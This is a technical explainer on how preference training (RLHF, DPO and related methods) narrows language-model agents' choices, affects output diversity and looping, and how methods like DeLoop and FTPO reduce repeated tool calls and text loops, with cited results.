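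This arithmetic holds whether or not A is the right tool. If A is right, success at this step rises from 60% to 92%. If B is right and the reward still favours A, success falls from 40% to 8%. Outcome consistency rises from 0.04 to 0.70 in both cases, so the reward determines whether the agent becomes reliably right or reliably wrong.

In this example the model already favoured A, and training strengthened that preference. This is usually called sharpening, which means moving probability onto responses the model already favoured, so that its responses vary less. Training can have the opposite effect when the reward favours a response the model rarely gives. If the agent picks the wrong tool 90% of the time, two runs agree 82% of the time. A reward gap of 1 in favour of the right tool, at $\beta = 0.5$, raises that tool's probability from 10% to 45%, but agreement between runs falls to 50%,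 so the agent is much more accurate but much less predictable. At $\beta = 0.1$, the agent would pass through this less predictable stage during training and end up picking the right tool almost every time.

Real training can stop before it reaches the optimum, and one set of weights has to work for every context, so the formula is a better guide to the direction of change than to its size.

### How slight preferences become near-certainties

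RLHF usually turns people's comparisons into rewards with the Bradley–Terry model. If a share $p$ of people prefers A to B, the reward gap is $\log(p/(1-p))$, and the best policy satisfies

$$\frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi^*(B)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)}\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

Slocum and colleagues give the example of a response that 80% of people prefer to the alternative. At $\beta = 0.1$, with a reference model equally likely to give either response, the odds that the trained model gives the preferred one are $4^{10}$, or about a million to one, so it would give that response 99.9999% of the time.

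Amplifying the majority preference can help an agent when the disagreement is noise, because it works much like taking a vote. In the preference dataset that Slocum and colleagues used, raters disagreed with each other 37% of the time, probably in large part by accident. Amplification does harm when the minority option is sometimes the right one. In another of their examples, 60% of the preferred solutions to geometry problems use classical constructions and 40% use coordinates. A model trained at $\beta = 0.1$ would try coordinates less than 2% of the time, even on a hard problem that can only be solved with them.

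Even when two responses are equally good, the raters' tastes can break the tie. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that people favour familiar text, a tendency they call typicality bias. They write the reward as the response's true value plus $\alpha\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$, since text that a base model finds likely tends to be conventional. (A base model is one that has had no post-training.) For responses of equal true value, the best policy then becomes

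$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{1+\alpha/\beta}$$

Any positive $\alpha$ sharpens the distribution. *Verbalized Sampling* estimates $\alpha$ by comparing helpfulness ratings within 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had judged equally correct. The estimate is 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another. At $\alpha = 0.57$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the agent in the example would go from choosing A 60% of the time to 94%, although neither tool is better.

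That last figure is only an illustration, because the researchers fitted $\alpha$ to the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole response. Their evidence is therefore stronger for the existence of the bias than for how much sharpening it causes. The bias also comes from human readers, so a developer who ranks an agent's runs with an automatic success check avoids that source.

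In practice, models do sometimes choose the same one of several equal options almost every time. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that when a prompt called for a uniform random choice, instruction-tuned models gave the same option in more than 94% of calls. On some prompts the gap between the scores was above 14, equivalent to odds of over a million to one. An agent that always picks the same one of two equally good tools is steadier, and its choices are no worse.

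### Is the KL penalty to blame?

Researchers disagree about what causes this narrowing, partly because they ask different questions about the same formula. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the KL penalty leaves some probability on every action that had some under the reference model, and concludes that the penalty prevents collapse. The proof is sound, but it allows that probability to be as small as 0.0001%. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, describe the loss of variety as the natural result of optimising the objective correctly. The conditions they name include a weak penalty and equal rewards. When two options have equal rewards, the formula keeps the reference model's odds between them, so an option that started 99 times less likely than the other remains 99 times less likely.

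*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead attributes the pressure to maximising average reward, which the KL penalty counteracts. This explanation fits the formula best, because the optimal policy returns to the reference model as $\beta$ grows and puts all its probability on the highest-reward response as $\beta$ shrinks towards zero. Slocum and colleagues do blame the KL term, but their objection is that one number controls both closeness to the reference model and variety. They propose separate settings, which would let a developer preserve an agent's alternatives without bringing back the reference model's habits.

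Like preference optimisation, outcome-based reinforcement learning sharpens a model. Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2025) prove in *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* that this training is most likely to reinforce the correct solutions to which the model already assigns high probability, because they are more likely to appear among its attempts.

### How much narrower are trained models?

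Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measured narrowing with a quantity they call the branching factor. For an output of $N$ tokens it is

$$B = \exp\left(\frac{1}{N}H(Y_{1:N}\mid x)\right)$$

where $H$ is the entropy of the output, a standard measure of uncertainty. The branching factor is the number of equally likely options per token that would produce the same uncertainty. An even choice between two tokens has a branching factor of 2. In the tool example, treating the choice as a single token, the branching factor falls from 1.96 to 1.33.

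The researchers mainly compared base and aligned models from the Llama-2 and Llama-3 families, where "aligned" covers instruction tuning as well as RLHF. They sampled 50 outputs for each prompt, on tasks that ranged from exam questions to news and stories. Alignment typically divided the branching factor by two to five overall. At the start of an output, it sometimes reduced the branching factor from about 12 to 1.2. The branching factor also tended to decline as an output went on, in both base and aligned models.

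They then tested how much accuracy on science and mathematics questions depends on the sampling settings. The cautious settings were a temperature of 0.6 and a cut-off that discards the least likely tokens. The loosest were a temperature of 1 and no cut-off.

| Model | Accuracy, cautious settings | Accuracy, loosest settings | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (base) | 54.0% | 37.0% | 31% |
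| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 63.0% | 50.5% | 20% |
| Llama-3-70B (base) | 78.0% | 63.5% | 19% |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 78.5% | 75.9% | 3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 66.3% | 59.7% | 10% |

Yang and colleagues summarise this as a drop of up to 31% for base models and typically under 10% for aligned ones. The smaller Instruct model doesn't fit this summary, since it lost 20%, slightly more than the large base model did. But within each pair, the aligned version was less sensitive.

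A drop in accuracy is also different from variation between runs. The two 70B models give better evidence on variation because they were almost equally accurate at the cautious settings. The standard deviation of their single-answer results was 27.8 for the base model and 16.4 for the aligned one. Post-training made these models' answers steadier without making them noticeably more accurate, but the comparison can't separate the effect of preference optimisation from that of the rest of the training.

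The branching factor predicts this steadiness less well than the paper claims. At the cautious settings, it was 1.31 for the large base model and 1.28 for its aligned version, although their standard deviations differed far more. Two reasoning models from DeepSeek had the same branching factor, 1.23, but the smaller one's standard deviation was nearly twice the larger one's. The branching factor is an average over all tokens, so it can hide differences in the few tokens that decide the answer.

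### Which stage of training removes the variety?

In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) followed the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model through its training, using the copies its developers released after each stage. The Think version writes out its reasoning before answering, and the Instruct version answers directly. Both went through SFT, DPO and then reinforcement learning, but on different data. The researchers generated 16 answers to each prompt on 15 tasks and measured how much the answers differed in meaning.

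| Version | Change in SFT | Change in DPO | Change in reinforcement learning | Variety kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |

The changes are percentages of the base model's variety. The SFT data probably explains much of the difference. Think learned from two related teacher models during SFT, and little variety was left for DPO to remove. Instruct started from Think's SFT checkpoint and regained some variety by training on examples from more sources, and DPO then reduced that variety. This explanation is plausible but unproven, because the evidence comes from one model family at one size and the two versions differ in more than the number of teachers.

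Other work differs on how much of the narrowing comes from SFT and how much from DPO. Yang and colleagues found that in the older OLMo-2 7B model, SFT cut the branching factor by 42.3% and DPO cut it by 20.5%. In the 13B model, DPO cut it by 25.6% and SFT by 14.9%. In a separate set of models, SFT lowered the branching factor from 4.05 to 2.35, and either DPO or PPO then lowered it to 2.17. Repeating DPO with fresh comparisons of the model's latest responses preserved more variety. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites a study by Liu in which SFT preserved diversity and DPO reduced it. Preference optimisation often narrows a model further, but SFT has often already narrowed it more. If an agent is steadier after both stages, the preference data may have contributed little.

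Some of the lost variety is wrong answers, and losing those improves an agent. Karouzos and colleagues separated out this part by measuring how much the correct answers alone had converged. On HumanEval, a programming test, less than 10% of the lost variety was among correct answers. The share was 57% to 64% on mathematics and 83% on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions. The same training can therefore remove mostly mistakes on one kind of task and mostly correct alternatives on another.

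The wrong-tool example has a real counterpart in TruthfulQA, a set of questions built around common misconceptions. Taking the most common of 16 answers made every model less accurate on these questions than using its single top-scoring answer, because the models converged on the misconception.

The meanings converged, but the range of words and phrases stayed level or grew. This is mostly good for an agent, since its decisions matter more than its phrasing, although differences in wording can still lead to different actions later.

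### Models can also be too varied

Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, compared the variety of models' outputs with the variety of people's. They measured the average similarity between two responses to the same prompt, then divided the model's figure by the human one. The model is too repetitive if the ratio is above 1 and too varied if it is below 1.

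They tested four instruction-tuned models of roughly 2 to 4 billion parameters. On survey questions, three of the four had median ratios of 1.6 to 2.9. On CodeNet, a collection of programs that people wrote to solve set problems, the ratios ranged from 0.74 to 1.64, so some models wrote more varied programs than people did. These models had already been through post-training, so it evidently doesn't guarantee narrow output.

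SFT on human responses brought the ratios closer to 1 from both directions. Skobelev and colleagues also prove that as a model's probabilities approach those of its training data, its variety must approach the data's too. If expert demonstrations use tool A 60% of the time and tool B 40%, a model that imitates them perfectly will reproduce that split, and two runs will choose the same tool only 52% of the time. Preference optimisation with a reward gap of 1 would instead make the split more uneven. SFT makes an agent steady only if the demonstrations are themselves consistent, which is more likely when they all come from one teacher.

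### From one response to a tool-using loop

Most of this evidence concerns single responses, and the formula gives a separate best policy for each context. A tool-using loop keeps producing new contexts, and preference data can miss some of them, just as expert demonstrations can. For example, if no comparison covers a booking system that returns half a record, the agent's behaviour in that case depends on how its training happens to generalise.

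In a small test of this kind, Yang and colleagues gave models a task, a partly completed plan and one message from the environment. In one example, a warehouse robot carrying a fragile package either reached the next corridor as planned or found it blocked by a cart while its grip sensor reported instability. Both the unexpected news and random characters in place of the message raised the branching factor of the model's next output. The increase was smaller for more heavily aligned models, and sometimes close to zero. An agent may therefore be least repeatable just after something goes wrong, although some of the extra variety could come from sensibly reconsidering the plan. Each trial included only one message, so the test can't show whether the model's output becomes steadier again over many steps.

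A single unsettled choice can make an agent's runs differ often, even if its other choices are steady. If nine choices are almost certain and the tenth is still split 60 to 40, two runs make the same ten choices only about 52% of the time. Longer runs need far more sharpening. For two runs to match through 100 two-way choices half the time, the agent has to favour one option with a probability of about 99.7% at every choice. Many of the differences will be harmless, but training on typical requests doesn't ensure that the agent will be steady at the rare step where a difference matters.

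Sharpening can also make an agent less likely to recover from a failure. Suppose tool A is down and only tool B will work. If the failure doesn't change the agent's probabilities, an agent that picks B 40% of the time has a 78% chance of trying it within three attempts. If training has reduced B to 8%, that chance falls to 22%.

A good agent changes its probabilities of choosing each tool when it reads an error message, and preference optimisation can teach it to do this. The preference data could favour tool A for ordinary requests and tool B after A has timed out, which would make the agent steady in both situations. If the data favours A everywhere, the agent could learn to keep choosing A even after it times out.

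In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) gave models this kind of one-sided training on everyday decisions with two reasonable answers, for example one that puts the individual first and one that puts the group first. The models came to favour the trained side, but they also became worse at choosing the other side when a prompt explicitly told them to. This happened with SFT, RLHF and DPO. In most of these failures, the models could no longer identify which answer matched the instruction. Further training on that recognition task alone restored much of the lost ability and left most of the default preference in place.

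The questions were about values, and the researchers deliberately made the training one-sided, so tool use may differ. If the result carries over, though, an error message such as "use B instead" might not be enough to make a heavily trained agent switch. It would then help to add examples to its preference data in which the agent has to recognise when B is appropriate.

There is some evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model unresponsive over several turns. In *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (2026), a model had to ask questions to find out what kind of help each user wanted. After training, it asked eight users with different preferences the same three questions in the same order. Its behaviour was repeatable, but it had stopped adapting to each user.

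## Can preference training stop an agent repeating itself?

An agent can get stuck in a text loop, where it generates the same passage over and over within one response and may never finish its answer. It can also get stuck in a repeated-call loop, where it finishes each response but keeps making the same tool call and getting the same result. Preference training can sharply reduce both kinds of loop if developers build the training pairs from the loops themselves. An agent trained this way wastes far fewer steps, but it doesn't always complete more tasks.

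### Why text loops start and keep going

Reasoning models often get stuck repeating text at low temperature. In *WAIT, WAIT, WAIT... WHY DO REASONING MODELS LOOP?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested open models on problems from AIME, an American high-school mathematics contest. They counted a response as looping if it contained the same sequence of 30 words or tokens at least 20 times. At temperature zero, the smallest Qwen reasoning model they tested looped in 76% of its responses and the largest in 37%. Every reasoning model looped less as the temperature rose.

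Models trained to imitate a larger model can loop much more than their teacher. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30% of its responses at temperature zero, compared with 4% for its teacher, QwQ-32B. A perfect imitator would loop no more than its teacher, so Pipis and colleagues attribute much of the looping to imperfect learning.

One way this can happen is that the model finds the useful next step hard to identify, while restating an earlier fact is easy. Suppose the teacher restates a fact with probability $p$ and otherwise takes the useful step. If the student can't tell the useful step from several others that look just as plausible, so that there are $n$ candidates in all, training leads it to give each candidate a probability of

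$$\frac{1-p}{n}$$

while restating keeps its full probability of $p$. With $p = 0.3$ and $n = 5$, each candidate step gets 0.14, so restating becomes the single most likely option.

At temperature zero, the model would therefore keep restating the fact, because each restatement leads back to the same choice. Some randomness lets it escape. A temperature of $T$ raises each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results, so in this example the chance of moving on at each attempt is 70% at $T = 1$, 52% at $T = 0.5$ and 10% at $T = 0.2$. Lowering the temperature to make an agent more repeatable may therefore make it loop more often.

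Pipis and colleagues tested this by training small models to find a path through a branching graph, where returning to the start represented restating a fact. At temperature zero, the models often went back and forth between the start and the first junction. They reached the goal about 5% of the time, compared with 20% for choosing a branch at random.

Loops also appeared when no part of the task was hard to learn. In another version of the task, the training examples were split equally among five branches, but the trained model was slightly more likely to pick some of them, and these tended to be the same ones each time it came back. At temperature zero, it kept trying the same branches and solved 44% of the graphs, compared with about 99% at the higher temperatures tested.

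Once a model starts repeating text, each repetition makes another more likely, much like the self-conditioning that Sinha and colleagues found with errors. In the graph task, including one endless loop in every thousand training examples was enough to make the probability of another repetition approach 1 as a loop continued.

Raising the temperature reduces repetition but doesn't fix its cause. In the harder graph task, the trained model's attempts at temperature 1 were still 2.7 times as long as a perfect learner's, because the model still gave the useful step too little probability.

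Preference optimisation could in principle make text loops worse, because some of the sharpening it causes has the same effect as a lower temperature. In the typicality-bias formula, raising every probability to the power $1 + \alpha/\beta$ is the same as sampling at a temperature of $\beta/(\alpha+\beta)$, which is about 0.15 when $\alpha = 0.57$ and $\beta = 0.1$. If the most likely option is to restate something, the sharpened model will restate it more often. But several ordinary instruction-tuned models in the AIME tests looped very little, including Phi-4, whose reasoning version looped heavily. Pipis and colleagues suspect that the looping comes from reasoning data, which contains a lot of restating and backtracking.

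### How often agents repeat failed actions

Repeated-call loops persist because the agent keeps facing nearly the same decision. If a call changes nothing and returns the same result as before, the agent may well make the same choice again.

*TIDE* (2026) measured how much agents repeat themselves, testing 17 models in five simulated environments. Its loop ratio is the share of an agent's actions that immediately repeat a sequence that has just left the environment unchanged. If an agent walks into a wall three times in a row, the second and third attempts count as looping actions.

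The share of actions in loops varied widely between models. On FrozenLake, a puzzle about crossing a grid without falling into holes, 63.3% of Mistral-7B's actions were in loops. Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 stayed at or below 0.2% in every environment. Larger models usually looped less than smaller ones from the same family, but on FrozenLake Qwen3-30B looped more than Qwen3-4B (37.7% against 32.0%). Reasoning also had mixed effects. The reasoning version of Phi-4 looped less than the ordinary one on FrozenLake (1.4% against 24.3%) but more on WebShop, the simulated online shop (35.7% against 2.6%).

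*TIDE* concludes that a low loop ratio is necessary but not sufficient for an agent to improve its performance as it goes along. It is clearly not sufficient, since Llama-3.1-8B rarely looped on FrozenLake but solved only 12% of the puzzles. Calling it necessary is too strong for whole benchmarks, because Qwen3-30B solved 61% of the puzzles despite its high loop ratio. One likely reason is that a stuck run continues until it reaches the step limit, so a minority of failed runs can contribute most of the looping actions.

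### What happens when the history is compressed

Long runs exceed the context a model can use, so many harnesses replace older steps with a summary. Chen and colleagues, whose DeLoop method trains agents to avoid repeated calls, found that summarising older steps makes agents loop much more often.

They ran Qwen3-8B on 300 tasks from CodeGym, which turns programming problems into puzzles that an agent solves through tool calls. Their exact-repeat rule (same call, same result) ignores differences in spacing and argument order, and a single repeat marks the whole run as looping. This threshold is much lower than *TIDE*'s, and it gives a share of tasks instead of a share of actions, so the two sets of figures aren't comparable.

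Qwen3-8B looped in 29.0% of tasks when it could see its full history. This rose to 57.3% when the harness summarised the history each time it passed about 4,000 tokens, and to 64.7% when the limit was about 2,000 tokens. These limits are very low by current standards, so the size of the effect may be different for agents with higher limits. Gemini 3.1 Pro looped nearly twice as often on the same tasks when the harness summarised its history, but Llama-3.1-8B looped in about 44% of tasks with or without summarising.

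The obvious explanation for the repetition is that the agent no longer has a record of what it has done. To test this, Chen and colleagues took 300 points from compressed runs and prompted Qwen3-8B for its next action, with and without the record of its latest completed call. It repeated that call 3.3% of the time with the record and 48.8% of the time without it.

A better record of past actions doesn't eliminate loops, however. Agents given summaries that listed every action tried still looped in 62.7% of tasks. In a quarter of the compressed runs, the agent repeated a call even though the call's exact text was still in its context.

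Qwen3-8B's looping runs also fail more often than its other runs (85% compared with 68%). Task difficulty probably explains some of that gap, since a hard task can make an agent both loop and fail.

Raising the temperature to 0.7 slightly increased the share of tasks with a repeated call, to 63.3%, although higher temperatures reduce loops in text. Randomness may still break up long loops, but this measure would not show it, because a run with even one repeat counts as looping. The runs at 0.7 were also longer, which gave them more chances to repeat a call.

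### Turning a loop into a training pair

DeLoop builds each DPO pair from a single run. The worse response is a repeated call, and the better one is the first later action that is neither a repeat nor the same call. DeLoop attaches both to the history just before the repeat, so the model learns what it should have done at that point.

In the grid example, the agent kept searching for unvisited servers without marking the one it had found. The preference pair uses the repeated search as the worse response and the agent's own later call to `MarkVisited` as the better one. The later action usually makes sense at the earlier point because the agent has done little in between except repeat itself. If the agent never breaks out of the loop, there is no pair for that repeat.

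The method doesn't need human judgements or a check of whether the task succeeded, and 82.6% of the pairs for Qwen3-8B came from failed runs. Chen and colleagues trained the model on 8,000 pairs and compared it with agents that used other remedies, all with the same summarised history.

| Method | Tasks with a loop | Success | Steps per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 57.3% | 25.1% | 15.0 |
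| Duplicate-call blocker | 46.7% (attempted) | 25.3% | 14.7 |
| SFT on solved runs | 42.7% | 21.3% | 10.6 |
| DPO on outcome-ranked pairs | 34.7% | 25.7% | 11.0 |
| Reinforcement learning with a loop penalty | 15.0% | 24.7% | 6.4 |
| DeLoop | 6.1% | 25.9% | 4.7 |

DeLoop nearly eliminates the loops and cuts the number of steps by two thirds, but the success rate rises by only 0.8 percentage points. That is two or three tasks in 300, which could easily be noise. The same model with its full history and no extra training solved 31.7%, so removing the loops did not make up for the drop in success caused by compression.

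The blocker refuses any call the agent has already made and returns the earlier result with a warning. Its 46.7% is misleading beside the other figures because it includes those refused attempts. If we count only calls that ran, the agent looped in 5.7% of tasks, slightly fewer than with DeLoop. But the blocker didn't change what the agent tried to do, so it saved almost no steps. It would also prevent useful repeats, such as checking a flight's status again, because it would return the old status. Together, DeLoop and the blocker reduced loops to 1.3%.

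### Why the pairs work

The label matters more than the use of DPO. Reinforcement learning that penalised every repeated step reduced loops to 15.0% without any preference pairs, and two other preference-based methods, IPO and KTO, reached about 12% with DeLoop's data. Chen and colleagues also ran a test on a separate set of 128 tasks, where 66.1% of tasks had loops before training. After DPO on pairs of actions picked at random from the agent's own runs, 69.5% still had loops. The same amount of training on about 1,000 DeLoop pairs reduced the figure to 9.4%. Preference optimisation therefore doesn't stop loops simply by making a model choose more firmly.

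The same point explains the weaker result for outcome-ranked pairs. The worse response in each pair is a random step from a failed run. Only about a quarter of the untrained agent's steps were repeats, so the model learns nothing about looping from most of these pairs.

SFT trained the model to imitate the actions that broke the loops, but loops remained in 37.7% of tasks because it never showed the model which call to avoid. DPO works mainly by making the repeated call less likely. During training, the average log-probability of the repeated calls fell from −40.6 to −132.6, while that of the better actions fell only from −44.0 to −51.1. DPO's loss depends only on the gap between the two, so the loss can fall even as both become less likely.

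Adding a term that directly rewarded the model for imitating the better action made the results worse. The better action became much more likely, but so did the repeated call, probably because the two share much of their wording and format. Loops returned in 27.0% of tasks.

The order of training also matters. In a smaller test, following DPO with SFT on solved runs raised the loop rate from 6.5% to 29.7%, and a second round of DPO then lowered it to 2.3%. A developer who fixes loops and then fine-tunes the agent on new demonstrations should therefore test for loops again.

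### Better decisions, or earlier stopping?

Fewer loops and steps are not enough to show that an agent is making better decisions, because an agent that submits an answer immediately will never repeat a tool call.

Chen and colleagues formalise this worry. Let $W$ be the number of working actions an agent takes after its history is first compressed. Suppose that, given what the agent can see, each of those actions has at least a probability $\delta$ of being a repeat. If the agent makes at most $\varepsilon$ repeats per task on average, then

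$$\mathbb{E}[W] \le \frac{\varepsilon}{\delta}$$

If at least one in ten of an agent's actions is a repeat, the agent can average 0.2 repeats per task only by averaging no more than two actions per task. To repeat itself less without taking fewer actions, it has to get better at telling new actions from ones it has already taken.

DeLoop's agent does seem to have got better at not repeating itself after training. Among steps 5 to 9 of the runs that lasted that long, the share of repeats fell from 22.3% to 4.1%. Among runs of 11 to 20 steps, the share with a loop fell from 69.1% to 29.2%. Shorter runs alone can't explain these drops, although the tasks that led to long runs may differ between the trained and untrained agents.

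But Qwen3-8B also learned to stop early. Chen and colleagues took 250 points at which an agent had looped and asked the model for its next action before and after training. The share of repeated calls fell from 15.6% to 6.0%, while the share of calls to `Done`, which submits the final answer, rose from 3.6% to 24.0%. The model chose the recorded loop-breaking action about 20% of the time in both cases. In some training pairs, the action that broke the loop was itself a call to `Done`, so training on them directly encourages stopping.

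Stopping early did little to reduce this model's success rate. On the 164 tasks where the trained agent typically answered within four steps, it succeeded 30.1% of the time and took an average of 2.7 steps. The untrained agent had the same success rate on those tasks but averaged 13.0 steps. The trained agent had apparently learned to skip unproductive steps.

With a higher learning rate, loops fell to 0.7%, the lowest rate in the study, but the agent averaged only 1.6 steps and its success rate dropped to 19.3%. Loop rate alone is therefore a poor measure of how well an agent works.

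The larger models give better evidence of improved decisions.

| Model | Tasks with a loop | Success | Steps per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43.7% → 2.0% | 17.8% → 19.4% | 17.5 → 5.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 57.3% → 6.1% | 25.1% → 25.9% | 15.0 → 4.7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 54.7% → 26.0% | 49.7% → 55.3% | 19.2 → 15.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 42.9% → 12.3% | 45.1% → 52.3% | 15.3 → 8.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 38.5% → 12.9% | 37.7% → 44.8% | 13.5 → 8.8 |

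Success rose by 6 to 7 points in the three models that kept working for eight steps or more, but hardly at all in the two that cut their runs to about five steps, which were also the weakest to begin with. Plausibly, removing loops helps a model that could have solved the task with the steps it was wasting, but does little for one that couldn't have solved it anyway.

For Qwen3-32B, the gain is about 21 tasks in 300, which is probably more than noise. It recovers most of the nine points the model had lost to compression. DeLoop raised the larger model's success from 46.3% to 51.3% even when the model had its full history. Neither result shows whether repeated runs of the same task are now more likely to end the same way.

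### Repeats worth making

After training, 69.8% of Qwen3-8B's repeated calls returned something new, up from 29.9%. But the agent made fewer repeated calls overall, and the published rates imply that useful repeats fell from about 1.6 per task to 0.3. When an earlier call had returned a different result, so trying again was reasonable, the agent repeated the call 36.1% of the time, down from 51.7%.

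The exact-repeat rule could be a problem for tasks where tools fail temporarily. If `book_reservation` times out twice with the same error message, the rule counts the second attempt as a loop, even though retrying was sensible. An agent trained on many such cases might give up after the first time-out. A developer could exclude temporary errors when collecting the preference pairs.

### Does the training carry over to other tasks?

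Chen and colleagues also trained a version of Qwen3-8B called DeLoop-Mix, adding 4,635 pairs from household tasks and command-line work to the training data. Looping fell in every other environment they tested, but by very different amounts, and the success rate did not always rise.

| Environment | Tasks with a loop | Success |
|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 55.2% → 27.6% | 37.3% → 38.1% |
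| Open-AgentRL | 79.0% → 73.5% | 43.9% → 45.5% |
| AppWorld (everyday apps) | 73.7% → 40.9% | 7.0% → 5.8% |
| ScienceWorld (science experiments) | 96.5% → 83.5% | 3.5% → 1.5% |

Transfer was strongest on BrowseComp-Plus, a web research test, where loops fell from 22.4% to 1.2% of 830 queries with no loss of accuracy. The version trained only on CodeGym reduced them to 6.4%, so the agent had learned something about repetition that wasn't specific to CodeGym's tools. This version also kept its general ability, solving 52 of 182 programming problems, compared with 53 before training, and following instructions slightly better.

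On CodeGym itself, DeLoop-Mix raised success to 30.3%, a clearer improvement than the original version achieved. Most of this gain could come from the added pairs from other environments rather than from the reduction in loops. Training only on those pairs raised CodeGym success to 31.3% while leaving loops almost unchanged, at 55.3%. The pairs may have taught the model something useful about acting in general.

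### Fixing text loops one token at a time

DeLoop's pairs compare whole tool calls, but a text loop can begin with a single word. Final Token Preference Optimization (FTPO) compares single tokens instead. It takes a response up to the point where an unwanted pattern begins, then trains the model to make the token that starts the pattern less likely and its alternatives more likely. FTPO came from Antislop, a project to remove overused phrases from models' writing. Liquid AI later used it in Antidoom, a method for stopping text loops in small reasoning models.

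*Jais 3* (2026) describes a much larger trial. Jais 3 is a family of six open models, built mainly for Arabic speakers and trained to use tools. Its developers applied FTPO to each model after SFT and before reinforcement learning. Before FTPO, the largest model, with 375 billion parameters, had the lowest looping rate of the six, at 5.4% of generations. FTPO reduced this to 1.9%. At a temperature of 0.1, the rate fell from 7.0% to 1.6%, so the low temperature no longer increased looping.

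After reinforcement learning, the final model looped in 0.8% of generations. That stage may have helped because its reward for following instructions included a penalty for repetition. Reinforcement learning doesn't always reduce looping. Pipis and colleagues found that Phi-4-reasoning looped about as much with a small amount of it as without.

FTPO doesn't seem to have seriously harmed the large model's abilities. Before reinforcement learning began, the model already scored between 94.6 and 97.5 on the mathematics and programming tests that *Jais 3* tracks. Those scores rule out a collapse, but detecting a small loss would require comparing them with scores from just before FTPO.

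## Does preference training on whole tasks make success steadier?

Preference training can raise an agent's average success on whole tasks, sometimes by a lot. It is less clear whether the agent then succeeds every time it repeats the same task, because the papers that introduced the methods below mostly report average scores instead of pass^k. The methods differ mainly in how they build training pairs, which is difficult for long tasks because Rafailov and colleagues designed DPO for one response to one prompt.

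### Why long runs are difficult for DPO

DPO's normalising term $Z(x)$ cancels when two responses share a prompt. In a run, each step has its own context and therefore its own normalising term. Two runs of the same task soon reach different contexts, so their terms generally don't cancel.

Let $s_t$ be the context at step $t$, $a_t$ the agent's action there and $R$ the run's total reward. The quantity $V(s) = \beta\log Z(s)$ measures how well the best policy can expect to do from context $s$ onwards. For that policy, adding up the steps of a run gives

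$$R = V(s_0) + \beta\sum_t \log\frac{\pi^*(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)} + \sum_t\Big(V(s_{t+1}) - \mathbb{E}[V(s_{t+1})]\Big)$$

The first term is the same for two runs of one task, so it cancels. The last sum measures luck, which is how much better or worse each tool result was than the agent could have expected. DPO leaves this sum out, so if a run fails only because the last seat sold during the conversation, training penalises the agent's choices for the failure.

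Shi, Yuan and colleagues (2024) argue in *Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Language Agents* that the normalising terms cannot cancel in tasks with many steps. This is true of a live booking system, but if a given call always returned the same result, luck would play no part and the terms would cancel.

Differences in run length cause a separate problem. DPO's score for a run has one term for each action, so a failed run of 40 steps can affect training far more than a successful run of five.

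The hardest problem is credit assignment, working out which step deserves credit or blame for the outcome. Suppose an agent looks up the booking, explains the rule, gets the customer's agreement and then books the wrong date. Training compares this run with a better one, and any opening steps that match word for word cancel out. After the first difference, training makes every action in the failed run less likely, including the correct ones. These errors may average out over many pairs, but the signal from each pair is weak.

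### Comparing whole runs

Early methods compared whole runs. In ETO, which Song and colleagues introduced in 2024, an agent first learned from expert runs through SFT and then attempted the training tasks itself. ETO then applied DPO to pairs of better and worse runs, and repeated the process with new attempts.

Shi and colleagues changed the loss, in a method called DMPO. The usual penalty applies to how differently the agent acts in each context. DMPO's penalty applies to how often the agent ends up in each context and takes each action there, which leaves one normalising constant for the whole task. Scaling each run's score by its length makes that constant cancel even when the runs differ in length. The result is DPO with a weight on each step:

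$$\phi(t,T) = \frac{\gamma^t\,(1-\gamma^{T-t})}{1-\gamma^T}$$

Here $T$ is the number of steps, counted from $t = 0$, and $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that the developer chooses. With ten steps and $\gamma = 0.9$, the first step has a weight of 1, the sixth 0.37 and the last 0.06. The weights fall over the run for any value of $\gamma$, so DMPO has a built-in assumption that early steps matter more and doesn't identify the step at fault. In the flight task, the serious mistakes tend to come late, when the agent changes the booking.

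Shi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on WebShop and on ScienceWorld, the set of science experiments. Both give partial credit, so the scores are average rewards between 0 and 1.

| Training | WebShop | ScienceWorld, familiar tasks | ScienceWorld, unfamiliar tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.631 | 0.568 | 0.560 |
| ETO | 0.698 | 0.685 | 0.611 |
| DMPO | 0.701 | 0.724 | 0.617 |

"Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Language Agents" presents DPO as a way to reduce compounding errors, and interprets DMPO's lead over SFT as a sign that it does so. But the experiments measured only average reward, at temperature zero and over three random seeds. A higher average could come from fewer first mistakes, better recovery or better knowledge of the shop. Testing the claim would require measuring accuracy at each step or breaking reward down by task length.

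In the paper's only test of length, Shi and colleagues grouped the failed training runs by length and trained a model on each group. With DPO, performance dropped quickly as the failed runs got longer, while with DMPO it held up. This is good evidence for the length correction, but it doesn't show how errors build up while an agent works.

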